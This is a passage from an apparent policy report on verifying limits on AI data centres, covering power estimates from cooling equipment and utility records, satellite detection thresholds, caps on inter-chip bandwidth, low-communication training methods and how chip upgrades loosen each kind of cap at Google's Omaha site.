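An electrical engineer has to visit a facility to check its rated capacity, which involves reading the ratings on transformers, switchgear and cooling units. To rule out hidden rooms, Baker and colleagues suggest adapting design information verification, an International Atomic Energy Agency practice in which inspectors check a building against its declared plans. During the same visit, inspectors could trace the power cables and confirm that every large circuit ends where the drawings show.

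Utility records can also help find undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues argue that countries can share electricity data more easily than most intelligence because it is less sensitive, and that inspectors could visit any facility with unusually high consumption. This works best for large sites. A data centre's load stays high and nearly flat day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night.

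The number of electricity customers with a similar load rises quickly as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with more than 10 MW, which probably leaves out some company-owned and Chinese sites. Inspectors could plausibly visit all of them over a few years. At 1 MW, the number of data centres is somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000, and hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses have similar loads. At 100 kW, a data centre's load is similar to that of millions of ordinary American businesses. All of this depends on the utility's cooperation, which a foreign government can't count on.

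### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Analysts can use satellite images to estimate a site's power draw without cooperation from the utility, the operator or the host country. Satellites can't measure electricity, but they can show the equipment that removes the heat it produces. Epoch AI estimates power from the type, number and size of a site's cooling units, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. For chillers that release heat directly into the air, the estimate depends mainly on the number of fans, which analysts can count only in images with a resolution of 30 cm or better. Epoch AI uses a separate model for cooling towers, which evaporate water.

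The calculation has two steps:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling system has to remove along with heat from the servers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power. Companies usually publish an annual average, but Epoch AI uses the ratio at full capacity, which tends to be higher because cooling systems use the most power on hot days. Google's average in 2025 was 1.09, while Epoch AI's default for the company at full capacity is 1.2. For a facility with 100 MW of IT power, total power would be 109 MW using the published average and 120 MW using Epoch AI's ratio.

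One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a combined cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW by standard industry figures. Cooling capacity should lie between IT power and facility power, and Epoch AI assumes by default that facility power is 1.2 times IT power, so the building's IT power should be roughly 175 to 210 MW.

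Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the figure given by Epoch AI's model, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. When it compared the model with other estimates, such as those based on the number of chips, the model's figures were 77% to 118% of those estimates. This test somewhat favors the model, because Epoch AI had already adjusted it using the same reference data after finding larger errors. A separate analysis suggests that 80% of Epoch AI's IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

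Suppose the cap is 20 MW of IT power and errors are equally likely in both directions. With an error factor of 1.4, a site estimated at 28 MW has about a one-in-ten chance of being below the cap, and a site estimated at 14 MW has about the same chance of being above it. For estimates between those figures, the images can give inspectors a reason to visit but can't show whether the operator has broken the law. If the cap applies to facility power, uncertainty about the PUE widens this range further.

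Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers, and the model returned 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

Other records can narrow the estimate. Data centres in the United States normally need air-quality permits for their backup generators, and the applications list the number and capacity of the generators. Operators often install enough to cover the site's peak power, but the largest AI sites increasingly install much less, so adding up their capacity can give too low a figure. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI compared six sources, got between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building, and settled on 147 MW.

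Cooling equipment shows how much power a site could use, which may differ from how much it is using. SynMax, a monitoring company, flew a thermal camera over a 50 MW data centre building in Vineland whose reported start date was October 2025. The cooling units were all in place on the roof, but they were cold, so the building wasn't running yet. It would count in full under a cap on rated capacity but hardly at all under a cap on load. Thermal satellites can make similar checks without a flight. According to DataCentreNews UK, the company SatVu takes thermal images by day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres.

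Very large AI facilities take long enough to build that a regulator can notice them long before they reach full power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that the largest sites take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power, including projections for unfinished sites. Free satellite images are sharp enough to show land clearing and new buildings during that time.

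### How small a site satellites can find

All of these estimates start with a site that someone has already located. The best public evidence on finding sites is still Joshua Clymer's classifier, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and none below. In their July 2026 paper, Koopmanschap and Barten report that it missed only four sites, of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. The sample therefore had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range.

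Smaller sites are harder to detect because cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW, as Koopmanschap and Barten explain. A 10 MW AI site can fit into about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings of that size have such equipment.

| Power | Typical cooling equipment | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Towers on 43% of buildings above 18,500 m² and 3% of smaller ones |
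| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers of some kind on 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 100 kW | Packaged air-conditioning units | On 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space |

A 10 MW facility would hold only 5,000 to 6,000 H100s, not the 10,000 that Koopmanschap and Barten assume, so satellites may be able to find somewhat smaller clusters of H100s than their paper suggests. But newer chips would give a 10 MW facility more computing power without making it easier for satellites to detect.

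Clymer's results show that detection is possible at 10 MW, but they don't establish the smallest detectable site. The paper considers only technical feasibility, so legal or political obstacles could keep inspectors from finding sites that are technically detectable. Deliberate concealment makes every method less reliable, and the paper treats its effect as very uncertain.

Satellite images and utility records are more useful together because they can fail for different reasons. A data centre inside an old warehouse may look ordinary from above but still appear in utility records as a steady 10 MW load. If a data centre has its own turbines, it may be missing from those records, but satellite images may show a long row of cooling units. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side, though they need permission to enter the country's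 airspace.

### AI, cryptocurrency and heavy industry

Even a perfect measurement of a site's power draw doesn't show what the electricity is used for. Cryptocurrency mines also run racks of computers day and night at a nearly constant load. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US government figures for 137 American mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. That average is above every threshold in the American measures described earlier. The largest sites reach 500 MW. Aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also have large continuous loads.

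A facility's heat doesn't show that it is used for AI either. SatVu also plans to use its thermal images to monitor blast furnaces and cement kilns. Building shape and the type of cooling equipment can rule out a steelworks, but they are less helpful for telling one kind of computing from another.

The Senate bill's hardware test excludes some non-AI facilities, but not all of them. A cryptocurrency mine above 20 MW that cools its machines by submerging them in liquid would count as an AI data centre under the bill, and so would a large supercomputer for weather forecasting. A government that wanted to exempt them would need inspectors to confirm that each exempt site was doing what its owner claimed.

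A facility can change what it uses its power for after the first inspection. The owner of a 60 MW cryptocurrency mine could replace a third of the mining machines with AI servers and keep the total load the same, so the electricity meter would show nothing unusual. New chillers might be visible from above, but only someone inside the building could confirm what they were cooling.

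## Capping network bandwidth inside the site

A site can draw much the same power whether its 10,000 chips are training one model or answering separate questions for thousands of users, but training produces far more network traffic. A law that capped the speed of the links between chips could therefore leave a site able to serve users but unable to train large models.

A law can also use bandwidth only to decide which machines count as one cluster. Another metric, usually operations per second, then sets the limit on their combined total.

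### Why training moves so much data

Large training runs rely on data parallelism, in which the developer puts a copy of the model on each of many groups of chips and gives each group different text. Each group calculates a gradient from its batch of text, which is a list of proposed adjustments, one for each parameter. The groups normally average their gradients before the next batch, because otherwise the copies would diverge.

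*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates this traffic for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits per adjustment, one gradient takes up about 810 GB. Meta trained the model in groups of 128 H100s, and a batch took about 6.2 seconds, so each group had to send and receive about 131 GB per second (810 / 6.2), or a little over 1,000 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) in each direction.

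| Connection from one group to the others | Time to send an 810 GB gradient |
|---|---|
| 128 links of 400 Gbit/s | 0.13 seconds |
| One link of 400 Gbit/s | 16 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 1.8 hours |
| 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s) | 75 days |

With all 128 links, the exchange takes a small fraction of the 6.2 seconds. With one link, it takes longer than the calculation.

A group that runs the finished model only has to receive and return text. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits can identify each one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 128 H100s can read about 40,000 tokens a second, which comes to 85 kilobytes per second. Training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

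Developers can also divide the model itself. In pipeline parallelism, each group holds a few of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results to the next group. For Llama 3.1 405B, a group sends 16,384 numbers per token to the next group and receives as many back. At 16 bits each, the numbers sent in both directions total about 31,000 times the size of the token. Pipeline parallelism needs much less bandwidth than data parallelism, and a limit has to be low enough to stop both.

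### One network, several bandwidths

A law that limits "bandwidth" to some number of gigabits per second could refer to any of the figures in this table, which describes a site with 10,000 H100s.

| What the figure covers | Bandwidth in each direction |
|---|---|
| One chip to the others in its server (scale-up) | 3,600 Gbit/s |
| One scale-out link | 400 Gbit/s |
| One server to the rest of the cluster | 3,200 Gbit/s |
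| All scale-out links added together | 4,000,000 Gbit/s |
| Narrowest cut through the cluster, if the network runs at full speed throughout | 2,000,000 Gbit/s |

The narrowest cut, which engineers call bisection bandwidth, is the smallest total bandwidth of the links between two equal halves of the cluster, out of all the ways to divide the machines. It comes closest to what a training limit needs to measure, because it shows how well the whole cluster can work on one job. The other figures can be high even when the cluster is divided. An operator could keep a 400 Gbit/s link on every chip but run only ten cables between the two halves of the site, which would reduce the narrowest cut to 4,000 Gbit/s, a five-hundredth of the original.

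Even that reduction wouldn't prevent training, because each half can average its own gradients first and then send the other half a single combined gradient. For Llama 3.1 405B, ten cables would carry that gradient in 1.6 seconds. A cap on the narrowest cut would therefore slow training much only if it were set far below the capacity of a normal network.

### Bandwidth as the test of a cluster

US officials have twice used bandwidth to define an AI cluster. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required reports on clusters that were housed in a single data centre, networked at over 100 Gbit/s, and had a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024). It kept the 10²⁰ threshold but raised the bandwidth threshold to 300 Gbit/s (Mayer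 Brown, *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*, law firm summary, 2024).

Both measures were triggers for reporting. Under the proposal, a company would have notified BIS every quarter of any such cluster it had acquired or planned to acquire within six months. BIS would then have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for clusters or models.

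The proposal doesn't explain the move from 100 to 300 Gbit/s. The higher threshold would have excluded clusters with 200 Gbit/s links, which were common in the A100's generation, while still covering H100 clusters with 400 Gbit/s links. The proposal also dropped the order's condition that the machines be in one data centre, so two distant sites with a fast enough connection could have counted as one cluster.

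Neither figure is in force. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule.

The proposal covers machines "transitively connected" by fast networking, so if A has a fast link to B and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster. This wording is worth copying because it stops an operator from evading the rule by arranging machines in a chain. But the text doesn't specify whether 300 Gbit/s refers to one link or to all the links between two machines. A server with eight 200 Gbit/s links would fall below the threshold on the first reading and far above it, at 1,600 Gbit/s, on the second. A drafter should add up all the links between two machines. Otherwise an operator could stay below the threshold by replacing one fast cable with several slower ones.

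How high to set the bandwidth threshold depends on the legal consequence of exceeding it. If a cluster only has to be reported, including too many machines creates some extra paperwork, and the drafter can choose a low number, such as the 25 Gbit/s in MIRI's draft agreement. For a cap on everything inside one site boundary, it is simpler to count every chip and omit the bandwidth test. The test is useful mainly when drafters want to exempt large sites whose chips can't train a model together.

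### Slow links between small groups

A stricter law would limit the links themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* has the most detailed design, which divides a site's chips into pods of 128, with normal fast links inside each pod and about 1 Mbit/s between a pod and everything else. A site with 10,000 H100s would have 78 full pods, with a combined outside connection of only about 78 Mbit/s.

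The design sets the limit at 1 Mbit/s because exchanging gradients takes far more bandwidth than sending text. A developer can reduce gradient traffic by exchanging gradients less often and by compressing them. If each method can reduce traffic a hundredfold, as the design assumes, the two together reduce it from 131 GB/s to 13.1 MB/s. The limit, which equals 125 kB/s, is about a hundredth of that but still above the 85 kB/s that inference needs.

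The same limit would also make pipeline training extremely slow. If a cheating developer spread one model across 128 pods and passed 5,000 16-bit numbers per token between them, each link could carry 12.5 tokens a second. Hundredfold compression would raise that to only 1,250 tokens a second. Llama 3.1 405B was trained at about 2.6 million tokens a second.

A limit this low creates problems for legitimate users. Loading a new 405-billion-parameter model into a pod would take 75 days, so the design includes a switch that allows full speed occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. Models that produce images or video may need more bandwidth than the limit allows. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests running these models only in certain pods with extra oversight.

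A pod can also train a model by itself. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 128 H100s complete about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, which exceeds the 10²⁴ ceiling that Scher and colleagues proposed. A smaller pod would lower that total, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* sets the pod size at 128 partly because larger pods run big models more efficiently.

Other proposals build the restriction into the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes chips that communicate at full speed within an authorised group and very slowly with anything outside it, and warns that such limits could affect other workloads. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes pods with fixed membership from an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or their total bandwidth. Aguirre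 proposes that each chip carry a hardware-enforced list of the chips it may connect to, which would directly cap the size of a cluster. A note in *Keep the Future Human* calls this control crucial because training large models currently needs very fast connections between chips.

Restrictions inside a chip are harder to remove than a slow cable, but regulators would have to wait for new hardware. The pod design with special switches would work with chips already in use, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates it could be ready in less than two years.

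### How NVIDIA stayed below an export limit

US export controls have already used a bandwidth limit, though on single chips. BIS's October 2022 rule restricted sales to China of chips that passed two thresholds. eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* gives these as 600 GB/s of data transfer and 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which equals a TPP of 4,800. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, as quoted in *Nvidia shipping replacement GPU to China after US ban* (2022), saw the bandwidth threshold as an attempt to restrict only chips designed for large networks in data centres.

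NVIDIA's A100 had a transfer rate of exactly 600 GB/s. A month after the rule appeared, Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) reported that NVIDIA had confirmed the A800, a new model for Chinese customers. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* gives the A800's transfer rate as 400 GB/s. NVIDIA said that nobody could program the chip to exceed the limit.

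AleksandarK reports in *NVIDIA Prepares H800 Adaptation of H100 GPU for the Chinese Market* that that reduction was the only difference between the two chips. A Chinese buyer therefore got the A100's full arithmetic speed and two-thirds of its chip-to-chip bandwidth, and could still join servers into a cluster with separate network cards. In 2023 NVIDIA did much the same with the H100 and sold the result as the H800.

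In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security removed interconnect bandwidth from the test, citing public comments, recent technology and its own analysis of the old rule's effect on national security. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the change as a response to workarounds. Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* explains that a chip now needed a licence if it passed either the existing performance threshold or a new one for performance density. Performance density is processing performance divided by the chip's area. The rule took effect on 17 November 2023. The A800 had the same arithmetic speed as the A100, so its lower bandwidth no longer exempted it from the licence requirement.

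The old rule was easy to comply with because a chip needed a licence only if it reached both thresholds. NVIDIA could avoid the requirement by lowering one figure and leaving the other unchanged. The cluster definitions of 2023 and 2024 also required both fast links and 10²⁰ operations per second, so an operator with twice that computing speed could have avoided the 2024 definition by using slower links. The old rule's bandwidth threshold of 600 GB/s was also far above the level at which training becomes impractical, so a chip could comply and remain very useful for training.

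### Training with little communication

Developers don't have to exchange gradients after every batch. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many batches. The groups then share only the changes in their parameters, combine them, and continue from the result. Newer versions also compress the changes or send them in pieces while the chips keep calculating.

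Google's latest version no longer makes the groups wait for each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions linked at only 2 to 5 Gbit/s. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for ordinary data parallelism. Models from the same family averaged 64.1% on benchmarks with the new method and 64.4% with ordinary training, though the paper gives no separate score for the 12-billion-parameter model.

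*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports controlled comparisons with ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion parameters. The longest run trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The model averaged 69.8 on text and 58.8 on images, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, did slightly worse on text than its ordinarily trained counterpart (67.9 against 68.4). On one image-captioning test, it scored 84.5, compared with 89.0 for ordinary training. The paper attributes most such differences to random variation.

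In the largest run, described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), up to 20 groups connected over the public internet trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. Most groups had eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips. Each group trained for 20 minutes, or 30 batches, and then spent about 70 seconds on communication, so its chips were calculating about 94.5% of the time. The groups used SparseLoCo, a compression method described in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025).

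There was no identical model trained in one place for comparison, so the loss in quality is harder to judge.

| Model | Training tokens | MMLU (general knowledge) | HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | WinoGrande (pronoun resolution) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B, over the internet | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 80.6 | 75.9 |
| LLM360 K2 (65 billion parameters), one cluster | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 82.9 | 76.4 |
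| Llama 2 70B, one cluster | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 84.3 | 80.4 |

Lidin and colleagues suspect that differences in data and training recipes explain most of the gaps. Both comparison models are also old, so matching them doesn't mean matching the best models of 2026.

The link speeds that Lidin and colleagues report, 110 Mbit/s for uploads and 500 Mbit/s for downloads, may be too low by a factor of eight. With the compression they describe, one group's update is about 2 GB. At the reported speeds, uploading it would take more than two minutes, and downloading the updates of 19 other groups would take about ten minutes. The reported time of 70 seconds fits much better if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which would make the download speed 4 Gbit/s, within the range Google used.

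#### What these results mean for a cap

Even with that correction, these runs needed far less bandwidth than the 100 or 300 Gbit/s in the American definitions, so a limit of that size between groups of chips would have stopped none of them. A network test for the site boundary may also need a minimum link speed below 1 Gbit/s, and many ordinary data centres have internet connections faster than that.

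Developers would need a large further improvement to train a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B under a limit of 1 Mbit/s. An update to such a model, compressed as in Covenant-72B, would be about 11 GB and take roughly 25 hours to send. Chips that finish a batch every 6.2 seconds would complete about 14,000 batches in that time. The runs described above exchanged data every 24 to 30 batches, and one earlier experiment with a very small model did so only every 500. Smaller models would need less improvement because their updates are smaller.

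The occasional full-speed window also needs care, because a pod could use it to exchange updates as well as to load a model. A window every 48 hours leaves about 28,000 batches between exchanges. If operators persuaded the regulator to allow one every hour, the gap would shrink to about 580 batches, close to the gap that worked in the small experiment. A window that let data into a pod but not out would prevent the exchange.

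Researchers disagree about how long a bandwidth cap could stay effective. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expects limits on chip networking to bring modest near-term benefits, which progress in distributed training may quickly weaken. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers it unlikely that better methods will close the gap between the bandwidth needed for gradients and for text, but expects the limit to need changes over time. Later evidence supports both views. Training methods now in use get around limits of many gigabits per second, but a limit just above what text inference needs is still far below what training large models requires.

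These results have limits. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly an eightieth of the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI gives for Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* also finds that the original DiLoCo still needs a lot of bandwidth when the groups synchronise, and that slow or failed machines can hold up the others. But wealthy developers don't need the methods that use the least bandwidth. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that links of 4 to 20 petabits per second between data centres were in line with existing trends and would support runs of at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

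A change in how developers train models could weaken even a very low bandwidth cap. If most of the computation goes into generating text for a model to learn from, isolated pods can do that work and send out only the text. A small group of well-connected chips can then use it to update the model. Each pod would be running inference, so its traffic would look like ordinary inference traffic.

### Inspecting cables, switches and traffic

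Inspectors need access to the halls, a diagram of the network and the settings of its switches, the devices that pass data between cables. As with a chip count, they don't need to see anyone's code, data or model. A switch's settings list the speed of each port and which ports may exchange data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that auditors can't tell whether a developer's report of its training is complete unless they know how the cluster was configured and which devices it included. The operator controls the switch software, so inspectors should compare the diagram and settings with the actual cables.

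A random sample works less well for cables than for servers. NVIDIA's reference design uses three cables per GPU, so a site with 10,000 H100s would have about 30,000 cables. If 1% of them broke the rules, inspectors who traced 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But ten cables are enough to join two halves of a site for training, and the same sample would have only about a 10% chance of including any of those ten.

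The pod design avoids this problem if each pod has a single visible exit. Inspectors can then check every exit, and cameras can watch the physical switch that selects low or high speed. Inspectors still have to look for hidden connections. A wireless device as fast as a 5G phone could carry about 500 Mbit/s, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests putting each pod inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. It also recommends monitoring the supply of network equipment, in case someone sells a fast cable as a slow one.

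Inspectors can also measure traffic at the exit. A pod capped at 1 Mbit/s can send at most 10.8 GB a day, so a byte counter will show a violation even if the operator encrypts everything. The counter has to belong to the inspectors, or at least carry their seal. Measuring traffic between individual chips is harder. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) lists monitoring taps on the network between chips among recent proposals, but reports that hardware for enforcing such rules is still mostly at the policy stage.

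Bandwidth limits are also unusually easy to reverse. If the operator has used software to slow a fast port, an engineer can restore its speed in minutes. Replacing removed cables takes longer, but at five minutes a cable, 50 technicians could reconnect 10,000 of them in about 17 hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this flexibility as both an advantage and a weakness, because governments can relax the limit if large training runs become safe but can also abandon an agreement quickly.

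An operator could reconnect the cables and finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP within four days, since 10,000 H100s can perform that much computation in about 56 hours. Monthly inspections would be too slow to stop it, so cameras and traffic meters would have to alert inspectors within hours. The regulator could gain more time by banning fast switches and spare cables from the site, since the operator would then have to bring them in past the cameras.

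## What each cap allows after a change of chips

The unit of a cap determines how much computing power an operator can gain from better chips while staying within the cap. Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, is a good test case because its three existing buildings and two expected ones span several generations of Google's TPUs.

### The Omaha site from 2026 to 2028

In its September 2026 update, Epoch AI estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents, measured at 8 bits, on 237 MW of IT power. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028.

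- Power: 395 / 237 = 1.7 times as much
- Computing: 904,000 / 199,000 = 4.5 times as much
- Computing per megawatt: 4.5 / 1.7 = 2.7 times as much

Each megawatt supports about 840 H100-equivalents today and would support about 2,290 in 2028. Every building has about 79 MW, so the differences between them come from the chips.

| Building | Start of operation | H100-equivalents | Per MW of IT power |
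|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 500 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 49,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 110,000 | 1,390 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 | 3,850 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 402,000 | 5,090 |

The last two rows are the least certain. Epoch AI expects Buildings 4 and 5 mainly because Google cleared land for them, and that land was still empty in May 2026. The projection has also changed a lot. In a table published in June 2026, Epoch AI had the site reaching 320,000 H100-equivalents in July 2027. It now projects about three times that capacity, a year later.

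### Four caps at the site's present size

Suppose a regulator had used one of four caps to freeze the site at its present size. The accelerator count, about 382,000 TPUs of four models at Omaha, comes from Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's dataset.

| Cap | Computing allowed with later chips (H100-equivalents at 8 bits) | IT power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 237 MW of IT power | 542,000 | 237 MW |
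| 199,000 H100-equivalents at 8 bits | 199,000 | 87 MW |
| 382,000 accelerators | 890,000 if all are TPUv7s; 3.4 million if all are Rubins | About 640 MW for the TPUv7s |
| Present speed of each network link | No limit | No limit |

The first two rows use the projected 2028 mix, in which Buildings 1 to 3 keep their old chips. That assumption favors the megawatt cap, because an operator who can't add power has a strong reason to replace its least efficient chips first. Refitting Building 1 alone with the chips projected for Building 5 would bring the site to 560,000 H100-equivalents. Refitting all three buildings would bring it to 1.2 million, six times the present figure, on the same 237 MW. The older buildings might need new cooling and wiring for denser racks, but the cap would allow the refit.

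Under the FLOP/s cap, Google could still install better chips, but it would have to remove old ones to stay within it. The swap would save electricity but add no rated computing. With the 2028 mix, the permitted 199,000 H100-equivalents need 87 MW (199,000 / 2,290 per MW). With Building 5's chips throughout, they need 39 MW, about half of one building's power.

How much computing the accelerator cap allows depends on which chips replace the current ones. About 264,000 of the chips at Omaha are TPU v5e's, a small chip from 2023, so the average chip on the site provides about half as much computing as an H100. The 42,000 TPUv7s make up 11% of the chips and provide about half of the computing. If Google replaced every chip with a TPUv7, the site would have 4.5 times its present capacity without exceeding the cap.

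It would also need far more electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to its database, lists 125,600 TPUv7s on 210 MW at the Lake Mariner site. That is about 1.7 kW of IT power per chip, compared with 0.6 kW for the average chip at Omaha. An accelerator cap therefore lets both computing and power grow. The starting count is less certain than the other figures, because Epoch AI usually estimates the number of chips from a site's power and the chip models its owner is likely to have, so an inspector's count could differ.

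The bandwidth cap doesn't limit size. Google could open Buildings 4 and 5, or ten more, as long as no link was faster than today's. Faster chips would lose some of their advantage in training, since each would do more arithmetic with the same connection. Dividing the site into pods of 128 chips limits how much computation one pod can do, but that limit also loosens as chips get faster. At 8 bits and 40% utilisation, a pod of H100s completes about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year and a pod of Rubins about 2.8 × 10²⁵.

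### How fast chips improve

One site's projected upgrade could be unusual, so longer records are a useful comparison. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems and measures growth in those that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened. Epoch AI tracks individual chips, including many that never went into a leading system.

| Measure | Source | Period | Growth per year | Doubles in |
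|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per chip, leading systems | Pilz and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 1.6 times | 1.5 years |
| Performance per chip, AI chips in general | Epoch AI | 2016 to 2025 | 1.36 times | 2.3 years |
| Performance per watt, leading systems | Pilz and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 1.34 times | 2.4 years |

All three rates are for 16-bit arithmetic. Pilz and colleagues give 90% confidence intervals of 1.5 to 1.7 for performance per chip and 1.25 to 1.43 for performance per watt. The performance-per-watt figure covers the whole facility, including cooling, though nearly all of the improvement came from the chips. Pilz and colleagues say the first two rows differ because leading systems mostly use leading chips. Epoch AI notes that number formats and circuits designed for AI brought gains beyond its rate of 1.36.

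Other estimates of efficiency growth are slightly higher. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) covers only the best chips, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives roughly 40% in 2026. The records for the largest sites give a similar rate. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power every ten months since mid-2024. Computing therefore grew about 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, so computing per megawatt grew about 1.4-fold a year. This is only an approximation, because different sites held the two records at different times.

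A fixed cap on accelerators loosens faster than a fixed cap on megawatts because newer chips do more computing but also draw more power. If the rates for leading systems continued for five years, an accelerator cap would allow about ten times as much computing as at the start, and a megawatt cap about four times as much. These figures are for an operator who always buys the best hardware and replaces all of it, which is the case a drafter should plan for.

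The Omaha projection is steeper than any of these trends. Computing per megawatt rises by a factor of 3.6 between Building 3 and Building 5, or about 1.9 per year. If it rose by a factor of 1.4 per year instead, the finished site would have about 606,000 H100-equivalents, and the 237 MW cap would allow about 363,000 with that mix. The computing allowed under the cap would then have grown by a factor of 1.8 in two years instead of 2.7.

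Epoch AI's steeper projection may still prove right. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell, a gain that would take five years at 40% annual improvement. Although the claim comes from the seller, a single generation of chips could surprise a drafter who relied on the historical average.

### More computing in sites too small to find

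Better chips also make a cap harder to enforce from outside. A facility that draws 10 MW, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, has roughly 7 to 8 MW of IT power. The computing this power supports has about doubled since the H100.

| Chips in a 10 MW facility | H100-equivalents at 8 bits | FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 5,000–5,900 | About 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| TPUv7 | 10,000–11,600 | About 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
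| As projected for Omaha's Building 5 | 36,000–42,000 | About 10²⁷ |

The last figure equals the limit on a training run in both Aguirre's essay and *A Narrow Path*. So by 2028, a site that satellites can barely detect might be able to complete the largest run that either proposal allows.

This problem arises sooner with a low FLOP/s ceiling. The ceiling of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in *A Narrow Path*, counted at 8 bits, equals about 5,050 H100s, which need around 7 MW of IT power. For the same computing, TPUv7s need 3.6 MW and Building 5's chips need about 1 MW. An operator could exceed the ceiling several times over before the site was large enough for satellites to find reliably.

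The largest sites will remain easy to see, but Epoch AI's coverage is already weak below 100 MW. At Building 5's density, 100 MW of IT power would support about 509,000 H100-equivalents, more than the largest known site had in February 2026.

Uncertainty about the chips inside a known site adds to the problem. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents. It had revised the assumed mix of chips to include far fewer of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs and about 84,000 of NVIDIA's much slower H20s. Its estimate of the site's power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. An inspector using the earlier estimate to enforce a FLOP/s cap would have been wrong by almost a factor of two, while the error would have made little difference under a megawatt cap.

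*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods into three groups: those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its permission, and those that depend on rules about the hardware. Satellite detection belongs to the first group. As more computing fits below 10 MW, a government has to rely more on methods in the other two groups, such as inspections and chip registries.

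### A chip that gains mainly at 4 bits

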